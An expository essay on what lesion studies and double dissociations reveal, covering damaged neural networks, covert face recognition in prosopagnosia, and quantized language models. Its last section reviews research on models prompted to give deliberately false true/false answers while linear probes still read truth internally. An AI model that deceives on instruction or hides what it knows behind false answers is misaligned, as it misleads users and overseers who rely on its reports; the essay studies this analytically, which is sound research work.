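Damage tends to undo this in reverse order. Suppose a regular word produces a sum of 8 and an irregular word a sum of 4. If damage removes half of the connections evenly, the sums fall to about 4 and 2. The regular word is still above the threshold of 2.2, but the irregular word is not.

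In 1995 Bullinaria and Chater used this kind of network to ask whether a system without modules could produce a double dissociation. They removed hidden units, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added random noise to the weights. Each kind of damage gave much the same result, with regular items surviving better than irregular ones. They never found the opposite in large enough networks, so they concluded that damage to a system without modules could produce only single dissociations.

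When a damaged reading network got an irregular word wrong, it usually gave the word its regular pronunciation, as patients with surface dyslexia do. Damage of this kind could therefore explain KT's trouble with irregular words, but not WB's trouble with non-words.

### When a single unit acts as a module

The condition that the network be large enough matters. In some early simulations, from 1978 and 1988, damage to very small networks without built-in modules produced convincing double dissociations. Bullinaria and Chater found the same effect in their own small networks, but it disappeared as they added hidden units.

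The reason is that in a small network, one hidden unit can decide the answer for a particular item. Bullinaria measures this with a contribution ratio, which is the input that an output unit receives from one hidden unit, divided by the total input it receives from all of them:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}\,a_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}\,a_k}$$

The ratio can be greater than 1 because some contributions are positive and others negative. Suppose an output unit receives 5, −4, 1 and 1 from four hidden units, for a total of 3. The ratio for the first hidden unit is 5/3, or about 1.7. If a lesion removes that unit, the total becomes −2 and the output switches from "on" towards "off". Now suppose 100 hidden units contribute 0.03 each, for the same total. The ratio for each unit is 0.01, and the network could lose any one of them, or even 20, without an error.

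Bullinaria compared two networks that had learned the same set of regular and irregular patterns. Many individual contributions were much larger than the total in the network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in the one with 100. In the smaller network, removing one unit could spoil an arbitrary handful of items, sometimes mostly regular ones. Accidents of training can thus produce what looks like selective damage to a module for regular items.

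To avoid random swings in the effects of damage, a network may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. If a network that large is impractical, Bullinaria suggests multiplying all the weights by the same factor instead of removing units. This approximates the average effect of damage in a large network without the random swings, but it doesn't resemble damage to one place.

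It is debatable whether the result from small networks counts as an artefact. If one unit does decide the answer for some items, the double dissociation correctly shows that the unit is special. Bullinaria objects that brains spread their work over vast numbers of cells, so a simulation in which single units are decisive is a bad model of the brain.

### Frequency and regularity

One result seemed to contradict the rule that regular items withstand damage better than irregular ones. In 1993 the psychologist Virginia Marchman trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs and then damaged it. The damage impaired the network's performance on regular verbs but left its performance on irregular verbs relatively unaffected.

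But Marchman had presented some irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. This is partly justified, because irregular verbs tend to be common in English, but it gave them an advantage unrelated to their irregularity. Bullinaria reproduced the reversal in a network with 100 hidden units. When irregular items appeared 20 times as often as regular ones, the network learned them sooner, and they were less vulnerable to damage. Bullinaria argues that Marchman mistook an effect of frequency for an effect of regularity.

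Bullinaria then trained networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, varying the ratio of their frequencies, and looked for the largest gap that damage could produce between the two types. With a suitable ratio, the gap could favour either type by almost any amount. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, large gaps appeared in both directions in the same network. Light damage mainly affected regular items, and heavy damage mainly affected irregular ones.

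If all the damage is of one kind, this is only a resource artefact, since more damage lowers both scores. But Bullinaria removed hidden units in some cases and connections in others, and the two scores fell at different relative rates. By choosing the right amount of each kind of damage, Bullinaria obtained a true crossover, so the 1995 conclusion was too strong. A system with no modules can produce a crossover double dissociation if two influences, here frequency and regularity, are in balance and the "patients" have different kinds of damage.

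Bullinaria argues that such a balance tends to arise in natural language, not just in simulations. Speakers gradually regularize irregular words or stop using them unless the words are very common, so the irregular words that survive are mostly frequent ones. Researchers could try to match their test words for frequency, but they generally can't find out how often a particular patient met each word while learning to read.

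During recovery, a damaged network retrained on its original examples relearns the easiest items first. Depending on the balance between frequency and regularity, this could turn a double dissociation into a single one, create a new one, or reverse the pattern in a single patient.

### Two injuries to one reading network

The best-known simulation of this kind concerns reading concrete words, such as "tent", and abstract words, such as "lack". Two patients show a crossover double dissociation between these kinds of words. PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Both had deep dyslexia, in which people misread words as others with related meanings (such as "river" as "ocean"), or something close to it.

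In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) built a network that reads a word aloud by way of its meaning. It learned 20 concrete words and 20 abstract ones. Letters activate a small group of hidden units, which activate some of 98 units that stand for features of meaning. A second network converts the meaning into sounds.

The network converts letters into meaning through two pathways. The direct pathway runs from the letters through the hidden units to the meaning units and often produces only an approximate meaning. The clean-up pathway runs from the meaning units to ten further units and back. It shifts an approximate pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word, as a spelling checker replaces a misspelling with a real word.

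Plaut and Shallice removed different proportions of the connections in each part, making 50 random lesions for each combination of location and severity. The table shows two of their averages alongside the patients' scores.

| | Concrete words read | Abstract words read |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network without 20% of the connections from letters to hidden units | 53% | 25% |
| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
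| Network without 70% of the connections from meaning to clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

The two lesions produced a crossover in the same direction as the patients'. Clean-up damage had this effect only when it was severe, and milder damage produced no reliable difference between the two types of word. This fits CAV quite well, since CAV's reading was very poor at first. CAV also did better with abstract words when matching spoken words to pictures, which suggests damage to the processing of meaning rather than of print.

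Every word goes through both pathways, but concrete and abstract words depend on them to different degrees. In the network, a concrete word has 18.2 features of meaning on average and an abstract word only 4.7. The many features of a concrete word drive the clean-up units strongly, so the loop can repair errors from a damaged direct pathway. An abstract word activates too few features for the loop to help much, so it depends mostly on the direct pathway. When the clean-up loop is badly damaged, concrete words lose this error correction, but the network can still process many abstract words correctly without it.

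Plaut and Shallice checked this explanation by examining the undamaged network. When it read a concrete word, most clean-up units settled near 0 or 1, which means they received strong input. For abstract words they tended to stay near 0.5. However, before the clean-up loop acted, the patterns for concrete words were closer to finished meanings than those for abstract words, which is the opposite of what we would expect if abstract words depend more on the direct pathway. The explanation is still plausible, but it also depends on the assumption that concrete words have richer meanings, which the researchers built into the network when they chose the features.

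Plaut (1995) presented this as a double dissociation in a network with "no separable components". The paper's title, *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, seems to contradict Bullinaria and Chater's claim of the same year. Bullinaria replies that the results agree and that the dispute is over the word "module". The two places that Plaut damaged contribute differently to the two types of word, so damage to them has different effects. Some psychologists would call such places modules. Others, following Fodor, would require a module to be innate and closed off from information elsewhere in the system, and these places are neither. Bullinaria recommends that everyone stop using the word.

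Bullinaria is right that much of the dispute is about what "module" means, but some of it remains even after we agree on a definition. If a module is a part that does one job and can be damaged separately, the clean-up pathway is a module. But its job is to tidy up meanings, and a neuropsychologist who saw only the patients PW and CAV would probably have inferred one store for concrete words and another for abstract ones. That inference would be wrong about the network under any definition of a module.

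The scores in the table are averages over many random lesions, but a patient has only one injury, a problem Plaut also raised. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, point out that random damage to either pathway in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. Two patients with opposite deficits could therefore have the same amount of damage to the same pathway and differ only in which connections they lost.

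Malharin and Magnuson looked for double dissociations in a simpler network, which links the sounds of words directly to their meanings. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between sound and meaning produced double dissociations at every level of severity. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired only concrete words.

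Plaut's network had only ten hidden units for 40 words, so some of its scatter may be another case of the small-network problem. The results still show how the habit of publishing striking cases could mislead. Someone who ran hundreds of random lesions and reported only the two most extreme would have a double dissociation from damage to a single pathway.

### What each unit responds to

In the experiments so far, researchers compared the effects of damage with the system's known overall design, but Medler and colleagues compared them with what each hidden unit had learned to respond to.

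They used a task devised by Bullinaria and Chater, in which the network must copy a string of eight binary digits. If the first four digits are all 0 or all 1, it must also flip the last three. For example, 01011100 should stay the same, while 00001100 should become 00001011. Copying is the rule, and flipping is a sub-rule that stands in for an irregular pronunciation.

Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks with 16 hidden units each, then silenced the hidden units one at a time. In an average network, about five of the 16 lesions left it better at the rule than at the sub-rule and about four did the opposite, so double dissociations were easy to find. Another five or so affected both about equally, and two or three had no effect.

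The researchers examined one network in detail to see whether these effects reflected real specialization. Ten of its hidden units each responded to a single digit of the input, and silencing any of these mainly harmed performance on the rule. Three other units responded to the strings that call for flipping. With any one of these silenced, the error rate on the sub-rule was 31 to 50 percentage points higher than on the rule. The researchers found no interpretable pattern in the remaining three units, and silencing them did little or no harm.

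They also gave each unit a specialization score, based on how much its activity varied across inputs. A unit that is very active for some strings and silent for the rest gets a high score. These scores accounted for 78% of the variation in the number of errors the lesions caused (R² = 0.78), so in this network damage was a good guide to which units were specialized.

Bullinaria and Chater had found only single dissociations on the same task in larger networks. Size is one likely reason for the different results, since each unit matters a great deal in a network with only 16 hidden units. Another is that the network examined in detail used an unusual type of unit that responds only to a narrow range of input. Such units may specialize more readily than ordinary ones.

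A second task, in which networks judged simple logical arguments, gave a less reassuring result. Medler and colleagues report on two networks with nine hidden units each, one with the unusual units and one with ordinary units. In the first network, silencing unit H5 caused 192 errors, all on arguments of the form "If … then". Silencing H6 also caused 192 errors, all on arguments with "Not both … and".

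The double dissociation was unusually clean, and it led to a correct conclusion about H6, which responded to "Not both … and". But H5 responded to both "If … then" and "Not both … and", and the network's errors gave no sign of the second response. Presumably H6 handled "Not both … and" well enough alone, so losing H5 did not affect the network's performance on those arguments. The lesion showed what the network could not do without H5, which was only part of what H5 responded to.

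The link between specialization and errors after damage also depended on the type of unit. In the network with the unusual units, specialization scores again accounted for most of the variation in the number of errors (R² = 0.81). In the network with ordinary units, they accounted for much less (R² = 0.13, not statistically significant). Medler and colleagues conclude that a network must have some specialized parts for damage to produce a double dissociation, but that researchers who relied on behaviour alone would have been wrong about what those parts were.

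### Damage to more than one part

Damaging more combinations of parts would have made the mistake about H5 easier to avoid. When one part can compensate for another, removing them one at a time hides what they do. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, examined this kind of problem on a larger scale by simulating the network of connections between the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the cortex, its outer layer. They damaged parts of the simulation and tracked how the loss of activity spread to other areas. With every standard form of inference from lesions, including double dissociation, it was easy to assign functions to the wrong structures.

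In real brains, damage to the visual cortex on one side can abolish responses to things on the opposite side of the visual field. A second injury, to a midbrain structure on the other side, can partly restore them. This is called the Sprague effect. The recovery shows that the rest of the brain could still produce them after the first injury, but something was preventing it from doing so. Someone who saw only the effects of the first injury could wrongly conclude that the damaged cortex was indispensable for those responses.

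Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, argue that, strictly speaking, researchers can work out what each part contributes only by testing every combination of damaged and intact parts. They then calculate a part's contribution with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members:

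$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\big]$$

If all $n$ parts start out damaged and are repaired one by one in some order $R$, then $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts already repaired when the turn of part $i$ comes. The function $v$ is how well the system performs with a given set of parts intact. The expression in square brackets is therefore the improvement from repairing part $i$, and the formula averages this improvement over every possible order.

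If a system has two parts and either can do the whole job, removing one at a time has no effect, so single lesions suggest that neither part matters. When both have been removed, restoring either one raises performance from 0 to 1, and restoring the other then adds nothing. Each part is restored first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

The number of combinations doubles with every additional part. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations. Their 148 stroke patients could not cover all of these, so they estimated the missing scores with a statistical model. Medler's networks, with 16 hidden units, would need 65,536 combinations each. Testing every combination of the microprocessor's 3,510 transistors is infeasible.

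Young and colleagues still found lesions useful. They studied a simple network that reproduced the way animals turn towards things, including the recovery after a second injury, and used the effects of lesions to work out in detail which structures contributed to which functions. This required a precise definition of "function" and a map of the network's connections. Neuropsychologists who infer modules from a pair of patients usually have neither.

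### What a double dissociation reliably showed

In all these systems, a double dissociation was good evidence that the two tasks did not depend on the system in exactly the same way. When the lesions were in two known places, those places usually had different functions, as with H5 and H6, and with the direct and clean-up pathways. But a double dissociation did not always require lesions in different places. Bullinaria's crossover came from two kinds of damage spread at random over one network, and Malharin and Magnuson's opposite deficits came from random damage to the same set of connections.

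The dissociations did not show what the parts were specialized to do. "Repetition", "Donkey Kong" and "abstract words" are names for tasks and materials that the experimenters chose, and no part of the circuit, the chip or the reading network was dedicated to any of them. Even in Medler's network, where the tasks matched the units fairly well, the errors suggested a name for H5 that covered only half of what it responded to. A double dissociation also did not show where one part ended and another began, since the flip-flop used all of its larger parts for both tasks. To find out what a part did, the researchers had to trace the wiring or record the activity of individual units.

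## Patients who cannot recognize faces but still respond to them

People with acquired prosopagnosia lose the ability to recognize faces after a brain injury but can still identify people by voice or name. In the 1980s, researchers reported that some of these patients responded differently to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, even though they had no sense of recognizing anyone. This covert recognition is the closest human parallel to a language model whose internal signal survives while its answers fail. Many researchers concluded that recognition itself was intact and that the fault came later. But a simulated network then produced much the same pattern after damage to the part that processed faces.

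### Evidence of covert recognition

Some of the evidence comes from skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2024) reviews studies in which patients' skin conductance differed between familiar and unfamiliar faces, although the patients did not consciously recognize the familiar ones.

Other evidence comes from tests in which patients learn to pair photographs of famous people with names. Some of the names are correct and others are not, so Robert Redford's face might appear with the name "Harrison Ford". Some patients learn the correct pairs in fewer attempts than the incorrect ones. Farah, in *Visual Agnosia* (2004), describes an experiment by De Haan, Young and Newcombe that found this advantage even for faces the patient had failed to identify beforehand.

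Reaction times provide a third kind of evidence. The same researchers asked a patient to sort printed names into actors and politicians while ignoring a photograph of a face shown with each name. Healthy people take longer when the face belongs to the other category. The patient did too, despite being severely impaired at sorting the faces themselves. In priming experiments, a face shown before a name also affects how quickly some patients respond to the name.

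PV, a patient with severe prosopagnosia, knew a great deal about famous people and showed covert recognition on indirect tests. In 1990 Sergent and Poncet showed PV eight faces together, and PV could not name any of them. After they told PV that all eight people had the same profession, PV said they were politicians, named seven of them and gave biographical details about the eighth. PV said these were the first faces PV had recognized in 15 years.

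Sergent and Poncet repeated the procedure with three more groups. PV named all eight actors but none of the singers or television personalities. When PV later saw the faces from all four groups one at a time, PV recognized none of them, including the 15 that PV had just named.

### Recognition cut off from awareness

The oldest explanation is that these patients' brains still recognize faces normally, but the result cannot reach the processes responsible for awareness. In a 1992 model by De Haan, Bauer and Greve, one module processes faces and sends its results to a separate system for conscious awareness. If a lesion damaged the connection between them, the patient would be unable to report who someone was, but the face module would still influence other tasks.

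Tranel and Damasio proposed a different disconnection, in which a familiar face activates the correct visual memory, but that memory cannot activate what the patient knows about the person's voice or name, or the patient's feelings about them. Bauer suggested instead that the brain has two routes for recognizing faces. Damage to the lower route, which normally supports conscious recognition, would spare the upper route, which produces emotional responses.

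Bauer's proposal fits the skin responses especially well. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on unconscious processing, notes the reverse pattern in patients with damage to the lower middle part of both frontal lobes, who recognize familiar faces but lack the usual skin response to them. This double dissociation is good evidence that the skin response depends on something that conscious recognition doesn't need. It does not show that face recognition is intact in prosopagnosia. A damaged face system might still send a signal strong enough to affect the skin but too weak to support naming, and frontal damage might eliminate the skin response for a separate reason.

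### A network with a damaged face system

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, tested the idea that prosopagnosia damages face recognition without destroying it. Their network had one set of units for faces, another for facts about people, such as their occupations, and a third for names. Each person had a pattern of activity in each set. During training, they adjusted the connections until a person's face produced the right facts and name, and the name produced the right facts and face. Activity passed back and forth between the units until the network settled into a stable pattern.

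They then damaged the part of the network that processed faces. The network had no separate part for awareness, so the damage could not have disconnected recognition from awareness. They compared the network's performance on overt tests, in which it had to produce information about a face, with its performance on versions of the covert tests used on patients.

| Test | What the researchers measured | Result after damage |
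|---|---|---|
| Naming (overt) | Whether a face produced the right name | Poor, or even at chance |
| Occupation (overt) | Whether a face produced the right occupation | Poor, or even at chance |
| Relearning (covert) | How quickly the network learned face–name pairs | Faster for correct pairs than for new ones |
| Visual analysis (covert) | How quickly the face units settled | Faster for familiar faces |
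| Priming and interference (covert) | Whether a face affected judgments about a name | It still did |

The network could do this because damage had left some of its old connections in place. These were part of a set that once produced the right answers, whereas the connections in an untrained network are random with respect to the pairs it has to learn. The surviving connections may be too few to produce a name, but they still favour the correct one.

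Suppose a name unit switches on when its input reaches 2.2, and damage to the network lowers the right face's input to that unit from 5 to 1.2. The face alone can then no longer produce the name. But the network needs to add only 1.0 to relearn the pair, compared with 2.2 to learn a new pair that starts from 0. In a priming test, the printed name also supplies input, so the extra 1.2 from the face helps the unit reach 2.2 sooner.

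Healthy people show a similar effect after ordinary forgetting. In *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for "Covert Recognition" in Prosopagnosia*, Wallace and Farah (1992) taught volunteers to associate faces with names, then waited six months for them to forget. As Farah recounts, the volunteers relearned the old pairs more easily than they learned new ones. Nobody would suppose that their memories had stayed intact but outside awareness, so faster relearning is weak evidence of an intact face system. But forgetting and brain damage may weaken memories in different ways, so the experiment does not establish that PV's face system was damaged.

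### How one weak signal can produce both results

Farah describes a "window of damage" in which patients have almost no overt recognition left but may still score high on covert measures. This dissociation is a resource artefact, where the resource is the strength of the signal from the face.

The gap can be surprisingly large. Suppose a patient knows 1,000 people and has some level of internal activity for each of them. Seeing a face raises the activity for the right person by $d$ on average, and every person's activity also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. To name the face, the patient has to pick the right person out of all 1,000. In an easier test, the patient has to say only which of two names belongs to the face. If the patient always chooses the person with the highest activity, the chances of success are:

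$$P_{\text{name}} = \int \phi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{999}\,dx \qquad\qquad P_{\text{two}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the bell curve of the random variation, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one wrong person's activity is below $x$. Naming the face correctly requires the right person's activity to exceed that of all 999 others.

| Signal from the face ($d$) | Correct when naming | Correct when choosing between two names |
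|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 41% | 98% |
| 1 | 2% | 76% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% |

When the signal's strength, $d$, falls from 6 to 3 and later processing stays the same, the patient can no longer name most faces but still chooses between two names almost perfectly. Someone who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that the signal was intact and that something had blocked it from reaching speech.

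Real covert tests differ from a choice between two names, and Farah's network did not work exactly like this. But in both, a small push towards the right answer is enough to shorten a reaction time or speed up learning, whereas naming requires the right answer to beat every alternative.

### The locality assumption

Farah argued in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994) that the locality assumption is probably wrong in general. The brain's parts constantly influence each other, so damage to one may change how the others work.

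Farah's network shows how a patient could lose awareness of faces but keep the ability to recognize them, even if the two are not separate components, as someone who assumes locality might conclude they are. Damage to the face units changes the activity that reaches the units for facts and names, which then send different activity back. Units that the lesion never touched therefore settle into different patterns, and the failure appears in the name units even though the damage is in the face units.

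Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, accepted much of this criticism. Crusio described the assumption as more or less equating a damaged structure's function with the defects that appear after its loss.

Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked how Farah's own models violated the assumption. The question is fair, because "working as before" can mean following the same rule or producing the same activity. After the lesion, an undamaged name unit still adds up its inputs by the same rule and with the same connections, but its activity changes because its inputs have changed. The network therefore violates locality only if locality requires the unit's activity to stay the same, and by that standard almost any connected system violates it after damage.

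Farah's explanation of covert recognition does not depend on settling this. In the model with 1,000 people, the signal weakens while everything else works as before, yet naming fails long before the easier test does. A neuropsychologist who kept the locality assumption would still have to consider whether the tests differ in sensitivity.

Another reply, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), pointed out that many cognitive neuropsychologists already shared Farah's doubts. It also argued that one can give up locality without accepting distributed representations, in which many units together stand for each person. A model can have a separate unit for each person even if its parts influence one another.

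### A partial disconnection

The best-known simulation of a disconnection is in *Understanding covert recognition* (1991). Burton, Young and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of PH, a patient who could not overtly recognize familiar faces but showed normal patterns on indirect tests. Their model has a recognition unit for each familiar face, which responds to any recognizable photograph of that person. Each unit connects to an identity node for that person, which gives access to other information about them.

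The researchers weakened the connections between the recognition units and the identity nodes but left the units themselves alone. The model then behaved much as PH had in tests of priming and interference. A face still activated the right identity node, but too weakly for recognition. This activity could spread to related people and occupations, and so affect responses to their names.

The connections had to be weakened rather than cut, because cutting them would have stopped the face from influencing names by this route. So the model's explanation also depends on covert tests picking up a signal that is too weak for overt recognition. The model differs from Farah's network mainly in where the signal gets weaker. Farah classes the model with the disconnection accounts because its visual units are intact. Pitcher and colleagues, who include Burton, group it with Farah's network as a model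 of a face system that is damaged but still partly works. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether the weakened connections count as part of the face system.

The two groups continued to disagree about which model was better. In *Simulating face recognition*, Young and Burton (1999) contrasted their model with Farah's. Researchers had developed theirs step by step to explain various findings about normal face recognition, while Farah's was built specifically to simulate covert recognition. This is a reason to prefer Young and Burton's model as a general theory, because a model built to fit one set of results deserves less credit for fitting them. But the original inference still fails, because Farah and colleagues needed only one working example to show that covert recognition can occur without an intact face system.

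After O'Reilly and Farah replied, Burton and Young's *Simulation and explanation* listed three remaining disagreements: what a model should explain, how much distributed representations matter, and how to account for cases like PV's, in which a patient suddenly recognizes faces overtly.

### Evidence about where the damage is

Cases like PV's are hard to explain if recognition is completely cut off from awareness, because a hint about professions should not repair a cut connection. They make more sense if a weak signal still gets through. Eight politicians seen together could each slightly activate the idea of a politician. That idea would then send activity back to all eight identities, raising some of them enough for recognition. Either damage to the face system or a partial disconnection could leave such a signal.

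Pitcher and colleagues found a similar effect in Herschel, a British man who became prosopagnosic after two strokes. They showed him photographs of ten famous people, usually six of each, one at a time. He recognized at least two photographs of each of four people but no photographs of the other six. When all the photographs of one person appeared together, he also identified King Charles, Paul McCartney and Priti Patel, who were among those six. In a second session five weeks later, this happened again only with McCartney.

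Each single photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, whereas each group stayed until Herschel answered. The researchers also told Herschel that all the photographs in a group showed the same person. They doubt that timing explains the difference, since Herschel took about six seconds on average to start naming the groups in the first session, including the time it took to ask the first question. Herschel never claimed to know any of the unfamiliar people who served as controls, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation.

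Brain scans offer more direct evidence of where a failure arises. Scans of Herschel's brain still showed regions that responded to faces, but the response was weaker than in healthy people of the same age. This suggests that Herschel's face system itself was damaged.

PH may be different. In *Recognition impairments and face imagery*, Young, Humphreys and colleagues compared PH with HJA, who could not combine the features of a face into a coherent whole and showed no covert recognition. Researchers had suggested from this contrast that PH's problem arose at a later stage of visual processing than HJA's. That is plausible, but the contrast alone does not establish it, because more severe damage at the same stage could also have abolished HJA's covert recognition.

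Barton, Duchaine and Albonico (2024) suggest that acquired prosopagnosia may be a family of disorders with different mechanisms, so one explanation may not fit every patient.

### Checking that the measures are equally sensitive

Before inferring that stored knowledge is intact and only its output is impaired, researchers need to show that their two measures are equally sensitive to partial damage to that knowledge. Otherwise, performance on one measure may survive simply because it needs less of the knowledge. Above-chance covert performance isn't enough, because intact knowledge should produce covert effects of normal size. Even normal-sized effects are uninformative if the test is so easy that damaged knowledge would produce them too.

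Even if the measures are not equally sensitive, researchers can work out how each one changes as the store deteriorates. In the model with 1,000 people, suppose a patient names 41% of faces and chooses correctly between two names 98% of the time. Partial damage to the store predicts that 98%, and an intact store with a fault after it predicts almost 100%, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. If the patient names only 2% of faces, partial damage predicts 76% on the two-name choice, while an intact store still predicts almost 100%. A score of 99% would then be evidence that the fault lay after the store.

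Researchers can obtain these predictions by damaging a simulated network's memory for faces in known amounts, which they cannot do to a patient. They can run the same check on a language model when a probe outperforms the model's answers.

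## A truth signal that stays readable while answers fail

*Quantized but Deceptive?* tested language models that others had already compressed, and concluded that these models still "know" the truth internally even when their answers are false. One compressed model's answers collapsed, and the paper's probes read truth almost perfectly, but these results come from different models, so they are not a clear case of a probe outperforming a model's answers.

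### What compression does

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly its parts influence one another. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, which can distinguish 65,536 values. Quantization saves memory by using fewer bits, but 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, and 2 bits only four. Almost every weight is therefore rounded to a slightly wrong value, so quantization is more like the random noise that Bullinaria added to all the weights of a network than like a lesion in one place.

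The 2-bit models in the study use a method called AQLM, which compresses weights in groups of eight. It replaces each group with an entry from a codebook, a learned list of typical groups. The 1x16 version has a single codebook of 65,536 entries. The 2x8 version has two codebooks of 256 entries and adds together one entry from each. Both use 16 bits for eight weights, or 2 bits per weight. The 2x8 version can also form 65,536 combinations, but it builds them all from two short lists, so it usually fits the original weights less closely.

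According to the developers' notes, the 2x8 version of LLaMA3.1-8B, ISTA-DASLab's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-AQLM-PV-2Bit-2x8-hf*, is 3.9 gigabytes, down from 16.1, and they trained it further after compressing it. This complicates any comparison with a lesion, because further training may break Caramazza's rule that damage must not reorganize what remains. The other version, ISTA-DASLab's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-AQLM-PV-2Bit-1x16-hf*, is an updated release trained for longer on more data, according to its notes, so the two versions may differ in their training as well as their codebooks.

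### Which model collapsed

The researchers tested the models on true and false statements about six topics, such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements. One true statement was "The city of Bhopal is in India". They also negated each statement with "not", joined pairs of statements with "and" or "or", and included 4,450 less tidy claims about common knowledge. The models had to answer "True" or "False" each time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from LLaMA3.1-8B.

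| Version | Affirmative | Negated | "And" | "Or" | Common claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 97.17 | 93.24 | 94.95 | 55.91 | 76.96 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 95.11 | 91.81 | 90.36 | 54.60 | 76.04 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.79 | 93.43 | 94.93 | 59.43 | 74.94 |
| AQLM 1x16, 2-bit | 85.11 | 92.03 | 91.34 | 48.78 | 75.93 |
| AQLM 2x8, 2-bit | 68.48 | 49.41 | 81.08 | 63.45 | 73.21 |

AWQ and GPTQ, two common methods of 4-bit quantization, didn't change the scores much. The 2x8 version did far worse, and on negated statements it was no better than chance. The "or" column is a poor measure of damage because the original model was already close to guessing, so its scores had little room to fall (a floor effect).

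The researchers' discussion of these results swaps the two 2-bit versions, attributing the collapse to 1x16 and presenting 2x8 as the remedy. The table is almost certainly right, because 2x8 also did worse elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ISTA-DASLab measured 68.2% for the original model, 59.7% for 1x16 and 55.3% for 2x8. A 2x8 version of another model, Mistral2-7B, also fell to near chance on negated statements, from 86.16% to 52.74%.

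The collapsed model's scores contain a clue about what it had lost. It judged only 68% of single statements correctly, but 81% of pairs joined with "and". Suppose that it had judged the two halves of each pair separately, with accuracy $a$ on each. In the test, both halves were true in about 50% of pairs, one half was true in 41.4%, and neither was true in 8.6%. If errors were equally common on true and false statements, the share of correct answers would be:

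$$0.5\,a^2 + 0.414\,[1 - a(1-a)] + 0.086\,[1 - (1-a)^2]$$

This predicts 96% for the original model, close to the actual 95%, but only 64% for the 2x8 version, well below the actual 81%. Assuming that the 2x8 version makes all its errors on one type of statement raises the prediction to 70% at most. So the 2x8 version probably had more usable information about the facts than its answers to single statements suggest. Perhaps its threshold between "True" and "False" had shifted for some kinds of statement, as in the model of Villuri and colleagues that always answered YES. Counting its "True" and "False" answers would help settle this, which accuracy scores alone cannot do.

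### The probes read other models

The researchers looked for a truth signal by training a linear probe at each layer on the model's activity just before it answered. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, as Villuri and colleagues did with kinds of argument. Accuracy rose steeply between the lower and middle layers, then levelled off near 100%.

According to their captions, the graphs of probe accuracy in the main text and appendix cover only the original LLaMA3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ version, both of which answered well under ordinary conditions. The paper reports no probe results for the collapsed 2x8 version, so it gives no direct evidence that this model kept a truth signal.

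The probes outperformed the 4-bit model's answers only when the prompt told the model to lie. Such prompts also led the original model to give false answers, so compression did not create the gap.

The researchers say a model "knows" the truth if a straight boundary can separate its internal features into true and false. By that definition, the original and 4-bit models know the truth, if the probes track truth at all. In the everyday sense, knowing something also means being able to use it, which a probe does not test.

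### Lying on request

A model that lies because it was prompted to is following instructions, so its false answers are not a sign of a fault. It may even have to work out the truth first in order to give them. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, an overlapping team told seven models to assess statements either truthfully or deceptively. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on affirmative statements for five of the models.

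| Model | Told to be truthful | Told to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 97.14 | 10.25 |
| Gemma2-9B | 97.94 | 15.87 |
| Gemma2-2B | 94.95 | 49.38 |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 99.47 | 60.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.06 | 92.16 |

When there are only two possible answers, a score of 10% contains as much information about the truth as a score of 90%. Reversing all of LLaMA3.1-8B's deceptive answers would make almost 90% of them correct. A model that had lost the information would score about 50%. The probe and the answers therefore agree in this case, because both still depend on whether the statement is true.

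Gemma2-2B, by contrast, scored between 48% and 50.1% on six of the seven sets of statements when instructed to deceive, including exactly 50.00% on comparisons of numbers. It may have given the same answer nearly every time. Mistral-7B mostly ignored the instruction. Only LLaMA3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B came close to systematically reversing their answers, although the researchers describe all of the models as doing so.

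They studied the internal activity of those two models with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that translates a layer's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They averaged the activity of each feature over all the statements, once for each instruction, and compared the averages in three ways:

$$D = \lVert \bar f_d - \bar f_t \rVert \qquad C = \frac{\bar f_d \cdot \bar f_t}{\lVert \bar f_d \rVert\,\lVert \bar f_t \rVert} \qquad O = \frac{|A_d \cap A_t|}{|A_d \cup A_t|}$$

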